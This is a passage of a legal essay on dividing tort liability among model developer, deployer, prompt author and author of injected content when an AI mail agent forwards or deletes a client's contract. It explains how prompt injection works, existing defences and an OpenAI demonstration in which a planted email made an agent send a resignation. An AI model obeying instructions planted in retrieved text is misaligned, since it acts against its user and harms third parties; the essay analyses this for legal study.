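# Apportioning causal responsibility for an AI agent's harm among developer, deployer, prompt author and injected content

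## Who contributes to an agent's action, and what the law asks about it

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks by using tools, for example to send mail or run code. It is built around a large language model, a program that a company has trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Unlike a chatbot's replies, which the user can use or ignore, an agent's output turns into actions, and some of those actions lose money for people who never dealt with the agent.

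Someone who loses money this way will probably look to tort law, the part of private law that lets a victim claim damages from whoever wrongfully caused a harm. But several parties usually contribute to an agent's action. One company trained the model, another set up the agent, somebody gave it a task, and somebody else wrote the documents it read. Courts have long experience of harms caused by several parties, but Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, remarks that very few cases of AI harm have reached them. The article summarises a Legal Statement on AI harms published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes English law for new technology. Because there are so few AI cases, most of the argument relies on older cases and hypothetical ones.

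### The four contributors

The developer trains and supplies the model. Training determines how the model tends to respond to a given input, including how readily it obeys text that looks like an order but comes from someone with no right to give one. Developers try to reduce this tendency, and *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes several methods. Instruction Hierarchy trains a model to prioritise instructions from more privileged sources, and SecAlign trains it to prefer the authorised task to an injected one. StruQ adds a front end that sorts instructions and data into separate channels, then fine-tunes the model to follow only instructions in the instruction channel.

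OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a separate model to find text that would mislead the agent in its Atlas web browser, rewarding the model when it succeeded. This attacker could test a text in a simulator, receive a trace of how the agent would have behaved, and revise the text. OpenAI then trained the agent's model against the attacks that worked and shipped the result to every Atlas user. So the model inside an agent reflects choices someone made at a particular time, and the same email might mislead one version but not the next.

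The deployer configures the agent, gives it permissions and puts it to use. It writes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before any request), picks the tools, and decides which actions need no human approval. These choices largely determine how bad a mistake can get. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the harm can be no worse than what an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. The post also recommends that while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading mail from strangers would then have only the powers that the deployer would give a stranger.

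The next contributor is the prompt author, who wrote the request the agent was carrying out and is usually the user. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that nobody can practically anticipate every scenario when specifying a task, and that the gaps leave room for unwanted side effects. But some requests are broader than they need to be. OpenAI advises users against prompts like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because wide latitude makes it easier for malicious content to steer the agent.

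The last contributor is whoever wrote the text the agent retrieves while it works, such as a customer, a newspaper or a thief. The writer may not know that the agent exists.

The list of four contributors is a simplification. According to Whittaker, the UK Legal Statement uses a longer list that includes data providers, foundation model developers, application developers, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties. Gabison and Xian separate the companies that provide models from those that provide agents, most of which get their models from other companies. One company can also fill several roles. For example, OpenAI trains the model behind Atlas and configures most of the agent, while the user decides which accounts to leave logged in.

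### How retrieved text comes to work as an instruction

A piece of ordinary software called the controller sits between the contributors and the model and assembles the model's input. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) lists the user's prompts, the interaction history, and the agent's tool calls and their results as parts of that input. If a user asks for a summary of the inbox, the controller passes the request to the model, which produces a call to the mail-reading tool. The controller runs the call and adds the messages to the input, and the model continues from a single stream containing both the user's request and the text of the emails. Labels can show where the emails begin and end, but they are also part of the input.

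Older software has a remedy for this kind of mixing. In SQL injection, an attack on websites, a visitor types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers can stop it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never runs a value as a command. Operating systems have a similar protection called Data Execution Prevention, which *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes as a rule that a region of memory may hold data or run instructions, but not both. A language model has no equivalent. David C explains that it doesn't distinguish data from instructions and only ever predicts the "next token" (a word or a piece of one), and therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into using them.

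The defences help only partly. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), delimiters and role labels are useful but do not create a hard boundary. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) likewise concludes that training models to rank instructions reduces the risk without eliminating it. The same survey cites a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which injected instructions worked on a GPT-4 agent about a quarter of the time. Developers have trained models against such attacks since GPT-4's release in 2023, but OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

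An agent that handles mail adds a further complication, because its user often wants it to follow instructions that it finds in the data. For example, a useful agent acts on a colleague's email asking for Tuesday's figures, even though the request comes from outside the prompt. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) discusses "trust layers", with system instructions at the top, the user's below them and instructions from tool data at the bottom. But a ranking only settles what happens when instructions conflict, and a user's broad request may conflict with very few of the instructions in the data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that a finer policy would need ways to identify new instructions inside the data and then decide which of them to follow. That decision is a judgement about authority, which people in offices also get wrong.

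From here on, "injected content" means any text in retrieved material that the agent treats as an instruction, whatever its author intended. Prompt injection is the narrower case in which somebody plants such text on purpose to make the agent act against its user or deployer. Injected content can also be accidental. For example, a supplier writes to a colleague and leaves an old line at the bottom of the thread, "please send the signed copy to our auditors", and the agent sends it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* refers to this kind of misreading when it mentions text that the model "erroneously interprets as an instruction rather than data". The two cases may look identical inside the model, but they are very different for a court, because the supplier did nothing wrong and a person who plants an instruction did.

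### The forwarded contract

Suppose a firm runs a mail agent that is allowed to send messages without approval. An employee asks it to "deal with whatever needs doing" in the inbox. In one of the messages there, a stranger tells the agent to forward a client's contract. The agent forwards it, and the client loses 100,000 euros.

The case is invented but plausible. OpenAI published a demonstration in which its automated attacker placed an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

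Here the company that supplied the model is the developer, the firm is the deployer, and the employee is the prompt author. The stranger deliberately wrote the injected content, so this is a prompt injection. We assume that the disclosure led to the loss. The employee works for the firm, and Whittaker explains that under English law an employer can be vicariously liable, or liable without fault of its own, when an employee acts wrongfully while using AI. The firm may therefore have to pay for the employee's contribution as well as its own, but the two contributions are different acts and we analyze them separately.

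An investigator with the agent's log could replay the run with one input changed and see whether the agent forwards the contract. One replay would show little, because such agents' behaviour varies between trials even on the same prompt. Gabison and Xian list this instability among the agents' known defects. The investigator would therefore run each version many times and count how often the agent forwards the contract. The rates below are made up for illustration.

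| What the replay changes | Runs in which the agent forwards the contract (invented) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| The employee makes a narrower request | 10% |
| The developer supplies a more resistant model | 2% |
| The firm requires approval before mail goes out | 1% |
| The stranger's message is absent | 0% |
| Any two or more of the narrower request, the more resistant model and the approval step | 0% |

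Each leftover risk has a plausible source. An employee who asks only for a summary of unread mail still has the agent read the stranger's message, and OpenAI says that well-scoped requests make attacks harder without removing the risk. Training also makes attacks harder without removing the risk. An approval step works only if somebody reads what they approve. The bottom row shows zero because nothing in the inbox asks for the contract without the stranger's message. This is a simplification, and a real system would more likely show some small number.

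In the top row, where every condition is the same as it was on the day, the agent still leaves the contract alone in 70% of runs, so on these figures the harm was the less likely outcome.

### Breach

Most claims of this kind would use the tort of negligence. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, give its elements: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty, the breach caused the harm, and the harm falls within the scope of the duty. They also note that an AI system is not a legal person anywhere, so the agent cannot be liable and any claim has to be against the people and institutions around it.

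Breach means taking less care than a reasonable person in the same role would. It depends on conduct, so it can't be read off the table. The employee's loose request triples the rate of harm compared with a narrower one, but if everyone at the firm writes requests like that and nobody ever warned them against it, the employee may not have been careless. Carelessness can also be irrelevant to the harm. David C advises organisations to log the model's inputs, outputs and tool use. A firm that kept no logs might well be in breach, and would have left its investigator with nothing to replay, but the missing logs did not contribute to the forwarding.

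Confusing cause with fault does practical damage. Porter and colleagues describe "liability sinks", people who take the legal blame because they were closest to the accident. Their example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, where the safety driver alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures. The employee who typed the request is in a similar position.

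Breach still shapes the causal question because it determines what an investigator should change in the replay. Robertson's (2009) procedure for a negligence case is to identify the injury and the allegedly negligent conduct, then imagine that conduct corrected just enough to make it non-negligent, with nothing else changed. The question is then whether the injury would probably have been avoided. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, also insists on tying the causal question to the tortious aspect of the conduct. For the firm, that aspect would be the missing approval step, not the fact that it ran an agent.

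The correction should be just enough to meet the standard of reasonable care. The 2% row assumes a more resistant model than the one the developer supplied. If reasonable care required only a slightly better model, that row corrects too much, and the right rate for the developer lies somewhere between 2% and 30%.

### Factual cause, scope of liability and apportionment

Once a court has found a breach, it faces three more questions. One is whether the conduct was a factual cause of the harm, meaning that it contributed to it. Porter and colleagues treat this as a threshold, which an actor meets by being a cause, even if it is not the only or most important one. On this view, all four contributors could be causes of the same forwarded contract. There are two competing tests for factual cause. The standard but-for test counts conduct as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it.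 The NESS test counts conduct as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the harm, and is mainly used when there were more causes than were needed to produce the harm.

Scope of liability limits which factual causes carry legal liability. Older books call it proximate cause or legal cause, terms that have caused confusion. Wright complains that the American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise US law for judges, had used phrases that merge the factual question with the normative one. He also cites a study in which almost a quarter of interviewees misread "proximate cause" as something like an approximate or estimated cause, and a quarter took "legal cause" to mean the opposite of an illegal one. The Institute's later Third Restatement puts factual cause and scope of liability in separate chapters.

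The rule in that third Restatement, as Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) explain it, limits liability to harms that come from the risks that made the conduct careless. The UK Supreme Court's *Khan (Respondent) v Meadows (Appellant)* (2021) illustrates this limit. A doctor negligently led a patient to believe that she did not carry the haemophilia gene. The patient later had a son with haemophilia, who was also autistic, and she would have ended the pregnancy had she known about the gene. The doctor's mistake was therefore a factual cause of all the costs of the boy's disabilities. The court held the doctor liable only for the costs of the haemophilia, since that was the risk on which the patient had sought advice. The lead judgment divides negligence into six sequential questions, with separate ones for breach, factual causation and the scope of the duty. Lord Burrows agreed with the result but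 did not find the six steps helpful, and set out seven of his own.

In the mail case, an approval step exists partly to stop confidential papers from going to the wrong people, so a leaked contract looks like the kind of harm the firm can be liable for. If the recipient had read the contract while driving and hit a cyclist, the firm's carelessness would have contributed to the collision, but few courts would make the firm pay for it. It is harder to decide whether the stranger's act is a superseding cause, meaning a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability for the harm. Despite its name, superseding cause belongs under scope of liability, because it excuses parties whose conduct did contribute to the harm.

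Apportionment divides the loss among those who are liable, usually by percentage of fault. The American Law Institute (2000) devoted a volume to it, covering cases in which several wrongdoers may be responsible "in varying degrees for a single injury". It is less clear what the degrees measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* reports that American law considers the strength of the causal connection alongside degrees of fault. That makes sense only if one cause of an event can be more of a cause than another, which the threshold idea of cause does not allow.

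A court can also let the victim collect before settling the shares. Under joint and several liability, the client may recover the whole 100,000 euros from any one liable party, which must then pursue the others for their parts. Gabison and Xian expect courts to fall back on this rule when several AI agents cause a harm together and nobody can separate their contributions. In the mail case, the stranger has probably vanished, so the client would lose the stranger's share if each defendant owed only its own percentage.

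## The case for the but-for test

English courts normally decide factual cause with the but-for test, so carelessness does not count as a cause if the harm would have happened anyway. In *Robinson v Post Office* (1974), a man injured at work received an anti-tetanus injection and suffered brain damage from a reaction nine days later. The doctor had not tested properly for such a reaction, but no test would have revealed one in time, so this failure did not cause the brain damage. The firm with the mail agent could try the same defence. If even a careful employee would have approved the outgoing message, perhaps because it looked like routine correspondence, the missing approval step did not cause the client's loss.

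The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce makes the fullest argument that the but-for test is good enough for AI. It published the final version of its Legal Statement on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The Statement does not bind any court, but Whittaker, one of the academics and practitioners its drafters consulted, points out that courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. The new Statement covers only people who did not set out to cause harm, so in the mail case it applies to the developer, the firm and the employee, but not to the stranger.

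### Opacity

The Taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", meaning that its outputs follow unpredictably from its inputs, its reasoning is opaque, and users have limited control over it. These features seem to make the but-for test hard to apply, because the test depends on knowing what would have happened otherwise. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that nobody may be able to recover the reasoning between input and output afterwards, and that in some cases it may even be conceptually impossible to determine what would have happened otherwise.

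The Taskforce accepts all this and still thinks the test will usually work. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's view that the challenges are "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those found elsewhere in the common law. That is only an assertion, but there are decent reasons for it.

One argument for the test is that courts often don't need to know what happened inside the model. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports the Taskforce's view that in many cases the tool's autonomy has no bearing on what caused the loss. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) discusses the draft Statement's example of a fridge that catches fire and burns down a house. The owner has to show that the fridge was defective, but not whether the fire began in its AI system or in a faulty capacitor. The example comes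 from product liability, where the owner need not prove carelessness, but the same reasoning applies here. To decide whether an approval step would have stopped the contract from being sent, a court needs to know what an employee would have done on seeing the message, not why the model wrote it.

Courts also already make findings about things they cannot inspect, such as the human mind. In *Khan v Meadows*, a case about a doctor's advice on the haemophilia gene, factual cause depended on whether the patient would have ended her pregnancy if she had been advised correctly.

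English law can also deal with missing evidence. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, separates two kinds of uncertainty that the Taskforce discusses. One arises when someone destroyed evidence or never gathered it. A court can then apply claimant benevolence, a principle from *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010). If the defendant's own breach made the claimant's case hard to prove, the court judges the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. A firm that should have logged its agent's inputs but didn't would therefore find it harder to deny that something else it did contributed to the forwarding. The principle would not obviously help the client against the developer or the employee, who had no part in the logging.

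The other kind of uncertainty comes from the nature of the AI itself. The Taskforce has some confidence in experiments as a way to address it. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* mentions simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails, which may help to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, the civil standard of "more likely than not". The replays in the mail case are experiments of this kind.

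The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, whose members act for claimants, thought the draft too complacent. It quoted the Taskforce's admission that whether courts will treat factual causation differently for AI "remains to be seen". The Association argued that injured people will struggle to find a lawyer because these cases are a large risk for law firms. The manufacturer of the burnt fridge would also have the software and the money for experts, while the owner would have neither. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, also found gaps in existing law that will leave some people harmed by AI without redress.

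These are good reasons to doubt that victims will win the cases they deserve to win. They are weaker reasons to replace the but-for test, because a claimant would need much the same logs and experts under another test of factual cause.

### When no single contribution was necessary

The but-for test has a known weakness when several wrongdoers each add to a harm and none of them alone made the difference. The final Statement adds a discussion of "material contribution to damage", the doctrine English courts use for some of these cases. Mishcon de Reya explains that it applies where several parties, each in breach of duty, contributed to a single harm and no contribution was necessary or sufficient alone. The claimant then only has to show, on the balance of probabilities, that a party materially contributed. Courts have applied the doctrine mainly to industrial disease and clinical negligence,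 but the Taskforce sees no reason in principle not to apply it to AI.

Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, relay the Statement's example. Two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. As they tell it, the example doesn't quite fit the doctrine. If neither discharge alone would have reached the threshold, each was necessary and both already pass the but-for test. If either alone would have reached it, each was sufficient. The case Mishcon de Reya describes needs at least three plants, for example where any two of the three discharges would have been enough.

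Mandagere adds that the doctrine requires several wrongdoers and damage that would not have occurred but for their combined conduct. On this account, the doctrine still applies the but-for test, but to the group as a whole. Supporters of the NESS test dispute whether this is an adequate way to treat redundant causes.

It also leaves the claimant to prove that the breach was in fact a cause of the injury. In *Holmes v Poeton Holdings* (2023), a worker had developed Parkinson's disease after long exposure to an industrial solvent. The Court of Appeal decided that material contribution can apply to an indivisible injury, one that does not get worse with each extra dose, although an earlier decision of the same court had said otherwise. The forwarded contract is indivisible in this sense, because the agent either sent it or did not. But CMS's *Causation of indivisible diseases* warns that winning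 this argument "doesn't get the claimant home", because the claimant must still prove causation.

Mishcon de Reya and Mills & Reeve both report that the Taskforce relies on a recent decision in which the Supreme Court endorsed material contribution as a more general principle, though neither firm names it. It is probably the UK Supreme Court's *Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd v The Financial Conduct Authority and others* (2021), about whether insurance policies covered business losses from the COVID-19 pandemic and the public health response. Slaughter and May (2021) explain that a policyholder only had to show that there was at least one case of the disease within the area named in the policy when the government acted. The insurers relied on the but-for test, but the court held that the test is sometimes inadequate. If this is the decision the Taskforce means, it supports the Taskforce only indirectly,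 because the court was deciding what the parties to an insurance contract could reasonably have intended, not who is liable for negligence.

The Taskforce keeps the Fairchild exception separate from material contribution. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the victim had mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several exposures, and scientists could not identify which one was responsible. Under the but-for test, each defendant could have blamed the other exposures, and the claim would have failed against all of them. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that it was enough for the defendant's breach to have materially increased the risk of the disease. Material contribution requires more, because the claimant must show that the defendant added to the harm itself.

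Mandagere quotes the Taskforce's suggestion that the "black box" nature of AI might lead a court to take a similar approach. That would be a large step from current law. According to A&O Shearman, courts have not applied the *Fairchild* exception outside personal injury, though the Taskforce notes that some people think they should. In a 2026 High Court ruling on COVID-19 infections in care homes, *Shaikh Abdul Rehman & Ors v Secretary of State*, the claims failed even though they involved personal injury. CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* explains that the exception is for cases in which current science makes it inherently impossible to prove causation on the balance of probabilities. The judge also refused to let the claimants present an increase in risk as a material contribution, since that would bring *Fairchild* into ordinary disease claims without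 its controls.

This caution supports the but-for test. An agent whose behaviour an expert can replay is a poor candidate for an exception based on the impossibility of proof. A rule based on risk alone would also treat a great many people as causes. Under such a rule, a developer that made the forwarding slightly more likely would be a cause of the loss even if the loss would almost certainly have happened anyway.

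### The calculation for the forwarded contract

The court already knows that the agent sent the contract, and it wants to know whether the agent would still have sent it if the defendant had been careful. A defendant might argue that the carelessness probably did no harm because the agent didn't send the contract in 70% of the unchanged replays, but that treats the court's question as a forecast.

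The law firms describe the experiment but give no formula for getting from the rates to an answer. Statisticians have one, for a quantity they call the probability of necessity. Suppose there are 100 copies of the day on which the agent read the stranger's message, identical except for the chance element in the model's output. The agent forwards the contract in 30 of them. If the employee had made the narrower request instead of the broad one in all 100 copies, the agent would have forwarded the contract in 10.

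Suppose the narrower request never causes a leak that the broad one would have avoided. Then the 10 bad days under the narrower request are all among the original 30, so it would have prevented the harm on the other 20. The real day was one of the 30, and we know nothing else that distinguishes it from the others, so the probability that the broad request was necessary for the harm is 20/30, or 67%. In general, the probability is (*a* − *b*) / *a*, where *a* is the actual rate and *b* is the rate under the safer alternative.

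| Contribution | Actual rate | Rate under the alternative | Probability that the contribution was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger's message | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| The missing approval step | 30% | 1% | 97% |
| The model | 30% | 2% | 93% |
| The broad request | 30% | 10% | 67% |

The safer alternative might sometimes cause harm that the actual conduct would have avoided, contrary to the formula's assumption. For example, a request to summarise unread mail might make the agent read the stranger's message more closely than a vaguer request would have. Suppose that on 4 of the 10 bad days under the narrower request, the broad one would have done no harm. Then only 6 of the original 30 bad days remain, the narrower request would have prevented the other 24, and the probability rises to 80%. So when the assumption fails, the formula's figure is too low, and a claimant whose figure exceeds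 50% would still exceed it after correction. The formula does need accurate rates, and whether anyone could measure them for a real agent is a separate dispute.

All four contributions meet the balance of probabilities standard, so the client can prove factual causation against the developer, the firm, the employee and the stranger at the same time, without relying on material contribution or Fairchild. The percentages can add up to 357% without contradiction because the same loss could have been prevented in several ways.

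Under this formula, the probability exceeds 50%, and the defendant counts as a factual cause, only if the alternative would have cut the rate by more than half, here to below 15%. If the narrower request had cut the rate only to 20%, the probability would be 33% and the employee would not be a factual cause, even though the broad request raised the chance of a leak by half. The defendant would be a cause of the entire loss at an alternative rate of 14% but of none of it at 16%. Courts generally decide past facts this way, treating whatever is more likely than not as having happened, though the result looks harsh.

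### Too many causes and no order among them

Critics complain that the but-for test gives a court a long, unranked list of causes, including parties nobody would think of blaming. If the client had never sent its contract to the firm, the firm's agent could not have forwarded it, so that innocent act scores 100%, the same as the stranger's message. The company that provides the firm's email would also score 100%.

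Defenders reply that the but-for test doesn't have to narrow down who is liable, because breach and scope of liability do that. The client and the email provider are excluded because neither was careless, and the employee may be too. A developer may be excluded even earlier, if the court decides that it owed no duty of care. A&O Shearman report that the Taskforce thinks it unlikely that the developer of a general-purpose model owes one for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Reading email is a foreseeable use of a language model, so this developer would probably do better to argue that it trained the model with reasonable care.

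Limits on the scope of liability then exclude some of the careless parties. The agent's unpredictability does not help them much. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce compares an autonomous AI with a child, whose limited autonomy usually does not break the chain of causation. The stranger's deliberate act gives the careless parties a stronger argument, and the Taskforce treats misuse by bad actors as part of legal causation, outside the but-for test.

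The reply is convincing up to a point. A test of factual cause that also tried to measure blame would duplicate the other elements, and do so less well, since a replay does not show what a reasonable employee would have typed. But two or three parties may remain after the sorting, and the but-for test cannot separate them any further. The figures of 97% for the firm and 93% for the developer express only how confident a court can be that each contribution was necessary, so they do not rank the parties' responsibility. If both contributions were necessary, either party could have prevented the whole loss of 100,000 euros, and the four-point difference does not help a judge divide it. Mills & Reeve mention that a party liable under a non-delegable duty, which it cannot pass on to someone else, may use the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 to seek a contribution from whoever was at fault.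 The but-for test does not determine the size of that contribution.

### The choice of alternative

A more technical objection is that the result depends on what the investigator puts in place of the defendant's conduct, even though the conduct itself is the same. If the investigator replaces the developer's model with the more resistant one, the rate of forwarding falls to 2% and the developer's probability of necessity is 93%. If there is no model, there is no agent to forward anything, so the rate is zero and the probability is 100%. But the firm might otherwise have bought a model from a different vendor, and that model might forward the contract in 25% of replays. The probability would then be 17%, and the developer would not count as a cause at all.

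The law already sets the alternative for comparison, which is the conduct that the duty required, as in Robertson's procedure. Supplying a language model is not careless, so supplying no model is the wrong comparison. The developer also has no defence in the fact that the firm would otherwise have bought an equally bad model. It had a duty to take care with its own model, and its rivals' products matter only as evidence of how much care was reasonable.

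The English case *The Empire Jamaica* (1955) shows both the principle and a weakness in it. The owners had sent a ship to sea without properly licensed officers, and there was a collision after the man in charge fell asleep. The missing licence had made no difference, because he was generally competent and would have been just as likely to fall asleep with one. But the owners could have complied with the rule either by having him licensed or by using another officer who already held a licence. That conclusion assumes the first option. Under the second, the owners would have had a harder case, because the other officer might have stayed awake.

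The mail case has the same problem, to a degree that varies by party. For the firm, the alternative is fairly clear. If outgoing mail had no approval step and reasonable care called for one, the investigator knows to add it. For the employee, OpenAI's advice against open-ended requests suggests a narrower wording, though a court might doubt that an ordinary office worker should know that advice.

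The test is hardest to apply to the developer, because a model's resistance to injected instructions is a matter of degree and reasonable care doesn't specify how much resistance is enough. Suppose models trained with reasonable care would forward the contract between 5% and 18% of the time. At 5% the probability of necessity is 83%, and at 18% it is 40%. Correcting the developer's conduct "just enough" means comparing the actual model with the 18% model, the worst that would still have been acceptable, and on that comparison the developer is not a factual cause. To establish causation, the client would have to persuade the court that any acceptable model would have had a rate below 15%.

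So the reply settles which alternative to use, but for the developer it turns much of the argument about causation into one about the standard of care, which courts are at least used to hearing. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce expects industry guidance and expert evidence to provide a "useful yardstick", and A&O Shearman note that the standard will change with the technology and each industry's common practices. A developer that supplied its model in 2024 would face a more forgiving comparison than one that supplied the same model in 2026, and could avoid liability on causation even if the replays were identical.

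## The case for the NESS test when causes are redundant

The but-for test gives odd results when a harm had more causes than it needed. Suppose two campers carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire could have destroyed alone. Because the house would have burned without the first camper's fire, and also without the second's, neither camper caused the loss under the but-for test. Wright and Puppe (2016) object in *Causation* that this result contradicts common sense and the way courts usually decide such cases.

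Richard Wright, an American tort scholar, and Ingeborg Puppe, a German criminal lawyer, began arguing separately in the early 1980s that the but-for test is a special case of a broader test, which Wright called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". They argued that the but-for test works only when just one set of conditions could have produced the harm.

### From Hart and Honoré to Wright

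John Stuart Mill argued in 1843 that, strictly speaking, the cause of an event is a whole set of conditions and not any one of them. In 1959 the Oxford lawyers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré applied this to particular events. They wrote that a condition can be necessary "because it is required to complete this set", meaning a set of conditions that together suffice for the result, even if the result would have happened without that condition. They treated this as a preliminary to their main project of working out from ordinary speech which few of the many conditions deserve to be called causes.

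The philosopher John Mackie published a similar idea in 1965 under the name INUS, which stands for an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Mackie's example was a short circuit that sets fire to a house. The short circuit is insufficient because it also needs something flammable nearby, and non-redundant because the flammable material would not have caught fire without it. The whole set of conditions is sufficient for a fire but unnecessary, because an arsonist could have started one instead. However, Mackie used INUS to describe general laws and kept the but-for test for particular events. In the case of the two campers, Mackie would have said that the pair of fires was a cause but that neither fire was one individually.

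Wright's 1985 article returned to applying Hart and Honoré's condition to particular events and dropped the attempt to select among the causes. For Wright, every member of the set is a cause, and which causes carry liability is a separate legal question. His 1988 article distinguished three senses of "necessary". In the strict sense, the result never occurs without the condition. The strong sense is the one used in the but-for test. In the weak sense, the condition was needed to complete some set of actual conditions that was sufficient, and NESS requires only this. In 2011 Wright answered critics by tightening the meaning of "sufficient".

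### The definition and the two fires

A condition *c* was a NESS cause of a harm *e* if there is a set of conditions such that:

1. every condition in the set, including *c*, actually existed;
2. the whole set was sufficient for *e*;
3. the rest of the set, without *c*, was not sufficient for *e*.

A cause can also act through a chain, in which *c* causes *d* in this sense and *d* causes *e*.

For the first camper, the set contains that camper's fire, a standing house, oxygen, dry fuel along the path, the right wind, and the absence of heavy rain or a fire brigade. Together these are enough to burn the house down, but the others are not enough without the fire. The first fire is therefore a cause, and the same reasoning shows that the second is too. The but-for test keeps the second fire when it removes the first, whereas the NESS test allows a set that leaves the second out. Wright and Puppe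 stress that leaving a condition out of the set is not the same as pretending it never existed.

The test also separates duplication from preemption, in which one cause produces the harm before another can take effect. Suppose the first fire destroys the house at noon and the second arrives at one o'clock. A set of conditions containing the second fire would be sufficient only if the house were still standing at one o'clock. It wasn't, so the second fire is not a cause.

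Defenders of the but-for test try to reach the same results by describing the harm more precisely. They argue that the house would not have burned "in a fire started by both campers" without both of them. Wright and Puppe reply that this description already assumes both campers were causes. If any detail may go into the description, the hat a victim was wearing becomes a cause of their death "while wearing that hat".

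Another way to repair the but-for test is to ask whether the harm would have happened without all the competing causes together, which is roughly how English courts use material contribution. That gives the right result for the merged fires. But the noon fire and the one o'clock fire also pass as a group, even though the later one contributed nothing, and so would the two fires grouped with an unrelated garden barbecue. Some further test has to show that each member contributed, and in Wright and Puppe's view, phrases like "material contribution" only restate that conclusion.

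### Section 27

American law has adopted part of this. Section 26 of the American Law Institute's Third Restatement makes the but-for test the general rule, and section 27 adds an exception for "multiple sufficient causes". Under this exception, each of several acts counts as a factual cause of physical harm if it would have been a but-for cause of that harm at the same time without the others. Both campers' acts therefore count as factual causes.

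The exception in section 27 is narrower than NESS. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, mention a case in which five people each put one drop of poison in a victim's coffee and three drops are enough to kill. One drop alone would not have killed the victim, so section 27, read literally, excuses all five. Under NESS each of them is a cause, because each drop forms a fatal dose with two of the others, which would not have been fatal without it.

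Wright and Puppe point out that the official comments on section 27 rely on NESS, but they fault the drafting of the rule itself. They also think its wording doesn't distinguish a duplicate cause from a preempted one. The rule refers to physical harm, and the client in the mail case lost money, so a US court would probably have to extend section 27 by analogy.

The four cases below vary the story of the forwarded contract. We assume at first that the agent behaves deterministically, so a message either makes it act or does not.

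### Two messages, each sufficient

Two people who don't know each other each write to the firm and tell the agent to forward the client's contract to the same competitor. The agent forwards it once.

Under the but-for test, neither stranger is a factual cause of the loss, because either message alone would have produced it. The firm's missing approval step is a factual cause, because a careful employee would have stopped the email whichever message prompted it. The test therefore implies that the careless firm caused the loss and that the two people who brought it about on purpose did not.

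Under NESS, the first stranger's message, the agent's permission to send mail, the employee's request, the model's vulnerability to such messages and the missing approval step are together sufficient for the harm. Without the message, the rest of the set is not sufficient, so the first stranger is a cause. The second stranger is a cause for the same reason.

This assumes that both messages contributed to the agent's action. If the agent opens its mail one message at a time and forwards the contract after reading the first, the second is like a fire that reaches a house after another fire has burned it down. The second message was not in the model's input when the agent acted, so no complete set contains it. An investigator can determine which messages the model had received from a log of what the controller gave it before each action.

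More often the controller will load the whole inbox at once. One message then appears above the other in the text, but that does not mean it acted first. A language model computes each new word from all of the input before it, so both messages have entered the calculation by the time the model writes the command to send, and neither process finishes first. Wright and Puppe argue that forces or doses of poison that combine before they reach the victim reinforce each other, however finely one describes what happened. On that reasoning both messages are duplicate causes.

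The model may still have read both messages and responded to only one, as a person might act on one letter and dismiss another as a joke. For human decisions, Wright holds that information contributed if the person considered it and it counted in favour of the decision. This is hard to check in a model by replaying the run. If either message alone makes the agent forward the contract, deleting one changes nothing, whether or not the model was responding to it. Replays can show that each message would have been enough, but an investigator would need to examine the computation inside the model to show that each played a part. If the strangers had asked for different recipients, the address would have shown whom the agent obeyed.

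### A deletion the agent was about to make

Suppose now that the only signed copy of the contract is in the firm's mailbox. The employee has asked the agent to delete everything more than five years old, which includes the contract. Before the agent reaches the contract, it reads a stranger's message telling it to delete it, and it does. The client can no longer prove the terms and loses 100,000 euros.

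The agent would have deleted the contract a few minutes later without the stranger's message, and the message would have made the agent delete it even without the employee's clear-out. So neither the stranger nor the employee passes the but-for test.

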